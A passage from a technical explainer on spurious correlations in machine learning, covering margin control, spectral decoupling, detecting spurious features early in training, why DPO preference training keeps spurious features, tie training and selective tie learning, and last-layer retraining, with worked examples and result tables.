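| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logistic loss reversed above u | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

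The advantage of margin control is clearest without group labels, which are usually missing when nobody has identified the shortcut. Margin control takes no longer than ordinary training, while the two-stage methods took two to nine times as long per pass through the data. However, each average comes from only two runs, and some vary a lot. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points.

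### What spectral decoupling leaves in place

Pezeshki and colleagues introduced spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation* for a different reason. In their analysis of wide networks, a weight penalty couples the training cases through a matrix that contains the squared strength of every feature. Penalising the outputs instead cancels these strengths, so a strong feature no longer suppresses the response to a weak one.

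On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune, two for each class.

On their coloured digits, accuracy with mostly reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned the method on those same test conditions. The network still used colour. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, it was right 9.4% of the time, exactly as often as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour when both were present. This is a success if the goal is to make a model use an ignored feature, but not if the model must disregard colour altogether.

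Lim and colleagues object that a classifier can still follow a shortcut after margin control. With a very strong penalty, all the outputs are close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. For an output f and a label y, adding the penalty (λ/2)f² gives, up to a constant,

(λ/2)(f − y/(2λ))²

This is the squared loss with smaller labels. Spectral decoupling therefore approaches the least-squares fit, and in Lim and colleagues' clustered data that fit already depends heavily on the shortcut. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 1 in a simulation with a ReLU network, the decision boundary under the penalised logistic loss moved to the squared-loss boundary.

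Both results hold because they concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature has the same size in every case, so it can produce equal margins by itself. If the core feature varies from case to case, a model can make the margins more equal by adding a shortcut that varies less. Margin control then puts weight on the shortcut even with unlimited data.

### Examples in which the features disagree

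Two features that always agree vary along only one direction, and each example in which they disagree adds variance along a second. In the earlier set of 200 cases, the first feature had the wrong sign in 1% of cases, and the smaller of the two variances was 0.036. If it had the wrong sign in 10%, that variance would be 0.34, and gradient descent would learn the correct rule roughly nine times as fast.

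The data often already contain such examples, but nobody has labelled them. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) find them from the network's outputs in the first few passes through the data. They prove that early in training, a feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared size multiplied by the difference between the number of examples that contain it in one class and the number in the other. Suppose that each class has 500 examples, and that the core feature appears in every example of one class and none of the other. If a spurious feature twice as large appears in 475 examples of one class and 25 of the other, its contribution grows 4 × 450/500 = 3.6 times as fast as the core feature's.

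Examples with and without the shortcut therefore soon have different outputs. The method clusters the examples by output and draws more often from the small clusters. Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than earlier methods. But drawing the same examples more often is a form of upweighting, so its benefit should fade with long training if the classifier can separate its training data. The benefit of subsampling or collecting new examples should not fade in this way.

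### Why preference training keeps spurious features

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by applying the logistic loss to the difference between the two responses. In their ICML conference paper *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO for a model that is linear in fixed features.

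Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and θ the change in the weights since the start of DPO. The margin on a pair is βθᵀΔ, where β is a constant that controls how far the model moves. When margins are small, the logistic loss is approximately (margin − 2)²/8 plus a constant. DPO is then close to least squares with the same target for every pair, and its solution satisfies

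Σθ = (2/β)μ

where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights in this solution are "generically" nonzero if spurious features either differ on average between preferred and rejected responses or correlate with the core features. More data of the same kind only brings the model closer to that solution. The error that remains when the spurious correlation changes doesn't shrink with sample size.

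The word "generically" hides important exceptions. With one core and one spurious feature, the spurious weight is proportional to

Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_sc μ_c

where c stands for core and s for spurious. The two terms can cancel. They do so if preferences depend only on the core difference and the expected spurious difference is proportional to it, as it is for Gaussian features with mean zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every correlated feature keeps some weight.

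A model can keep weight on a spurious feature even when every training label is correct. Suppose the better response leads in the core feature by 1 in half the pairs and by 3 in the other half. A spurious feature also differs by 1 in every pair, and favours the better response 90% of the time. The core feature alone would give some pairs three times the margin of others, so adding the spurious feature brings the margins closer to their common target. The fit gives the core feature a weight of 0.295 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.328, in units of the target. When the core lead is 1 and the spurious feature favours the worse response, the model therefore scores the worse response higher.

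### How ties shrink the spurious weight

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. It adds ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Each tie gets a random winner, and the loss function stays the same. For a tie with margin m, the loss averaged over the two possible labels is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2, so training pushes m towards zero. The core features are equal in a tie and contribute nothing to m, so training can reduce m only by reducing the spurious weights.

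In the small example, ties with a spurious difference of 1 have this effect:

| Share of ties in the data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin when a core lead of 1 meets an opposing spurious difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.295 | 0.328 | −0.03 |
| 10% | 0.315 | 0.267 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.366 | 0.108 | 0.26 |

Ties add variance along the spurious direction without adding any correlation with the winner. They work better if the two responses differ more. When the spurious features all have variance v in the ordinary pairs and variance σ² in the ties, Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights shrink at least by the factor

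αv / (αv + (1 − α)σ²)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs. With 30% ties and σ² = 5v, this is 0.32. The proof assumes that the ties don't strengthen whatever else pulls the model towards the spurious features.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, tracked quality almost perfectly in the training data. For the tests, they kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it:

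| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious details still follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious details differ as much as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate series of runs, making half of the data ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 22.3 points. Making only 10% of it ties raised accuracy by 11.4 points, just over half as much.

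The improvement from ties probably isn't due to the extra data they add, because the two sets of ties were the same size and one helped much more. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it reached about 70%. These experiments don't test whether ties work on natural preference data, where nobody has a list of the spurious details.

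### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, July 2026) presented the method to a wider audience. One reader objected that developers can only observe which responses look good to a judge, not which ones are good. If the labels follow a quick judgement, the model will learn to satisfy quick judgement, because nothing predicts the labels better. The reader suggested using a slower, more careful judge to find the ties, and asked for a real test of the idea.

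The reply accepted that tie training can't make a model better than the most careful judgement available, but it can reduce the weight a model puts on features that impress only a hasty judge. It helps when a model learns to rely on the wrong features from correct labels, but it doesn't fix incorrect labels.

We can calculate the limit exactly in the linear model. Suppose a judge scores responses by their core quality plus k times their appearance. If the judge scores two responses equally, the better-looking one is lower in quality, by k for each extra unit of appearance. Training on such ties pushes the model's weight on appearance towards k times its weight on quality. With k = 0.2, a model that started with nearly equal weights would improve considerably, but its weight on appearance would move towards a fifth of its weight on quality rather than zero.

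Labeling these close pairs at random could be better than asking the judge to pick a winner, because random labels don't favor appearance. A judge with a slight bias toward appearance would often choose the better-looking response, and training on those labels would give the model the same bias.

Training on ties can also harm performance. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, but that versions of DPO that treat a tie as a possible outcome avoided this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives every tie the label that opposes the style bias, and weights the ties so that the average style difference over all the data is zero. This removes the initial push towards style, but style can still gain weight through its correlation with facts.

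### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already rates its two responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this in October 2026 to choose ties. They first train a model on ordinary pairs, then measure its margin m on each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. This doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features. If the spurious differences in the ties are Gaussian and vary in the same way as in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

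m tanh(m/2)

A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with a new version of the hotel task and a second task. In the second task, the model had to choose the safe one of two responses, and the safe response usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. They selected 500 ties from 2,000 candidates. When they reversed the correlation, the hotel model chose correctly 92.1% of the time after training on the selected ties and 74.6% of the time after training on 500 random ones. For the emoji model, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The selected ties also did better in a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, with 62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis.

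Training on all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on ordinary emoji data from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is natural, since the emojis do predict the answer there. The timing of the ties also mattered. A hotel model trained on pairs and ties from the start reached 95.3% under the reversed correlation, but one trained on the pairs alone before the ties were added reached only 80.2%. Adding ties to a finished model may therefore give only part of the benefit.

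### Retraining the last layer

All of these remedies change how the whole model trains. The previous section described retraining only the last layer to find out what a network represents. In 2023, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that retraining that layer on balanced data is also enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations. This works when the network already represents the core feature but gives it too little weight.

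The last layer is a linear model, so it needs enough balanced examples. In CelebA, the rarest group, blond men, has 1,387 training images, so four groups of that size make a balanced set of 5,548. That exceeds the 2,048 features that feed the last layer of a ResNet-50, a common image network. With only 100 images per group, the layer would have more weights than examples, and learned features with a large variance would again have an advantage.

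For language models, last-layer retraining means training a linear probe on balanced examples, which takes far less compute than fine-tuning. The main difficulty is obtaining the balanced data. Moya and colleagues note that such remedies often require someone to know or label the spurious feature, whereas ties can reduce the weight on features that nobody has identified. Retraining the last layer also can't supply a feature that the earlier layers don't compute.
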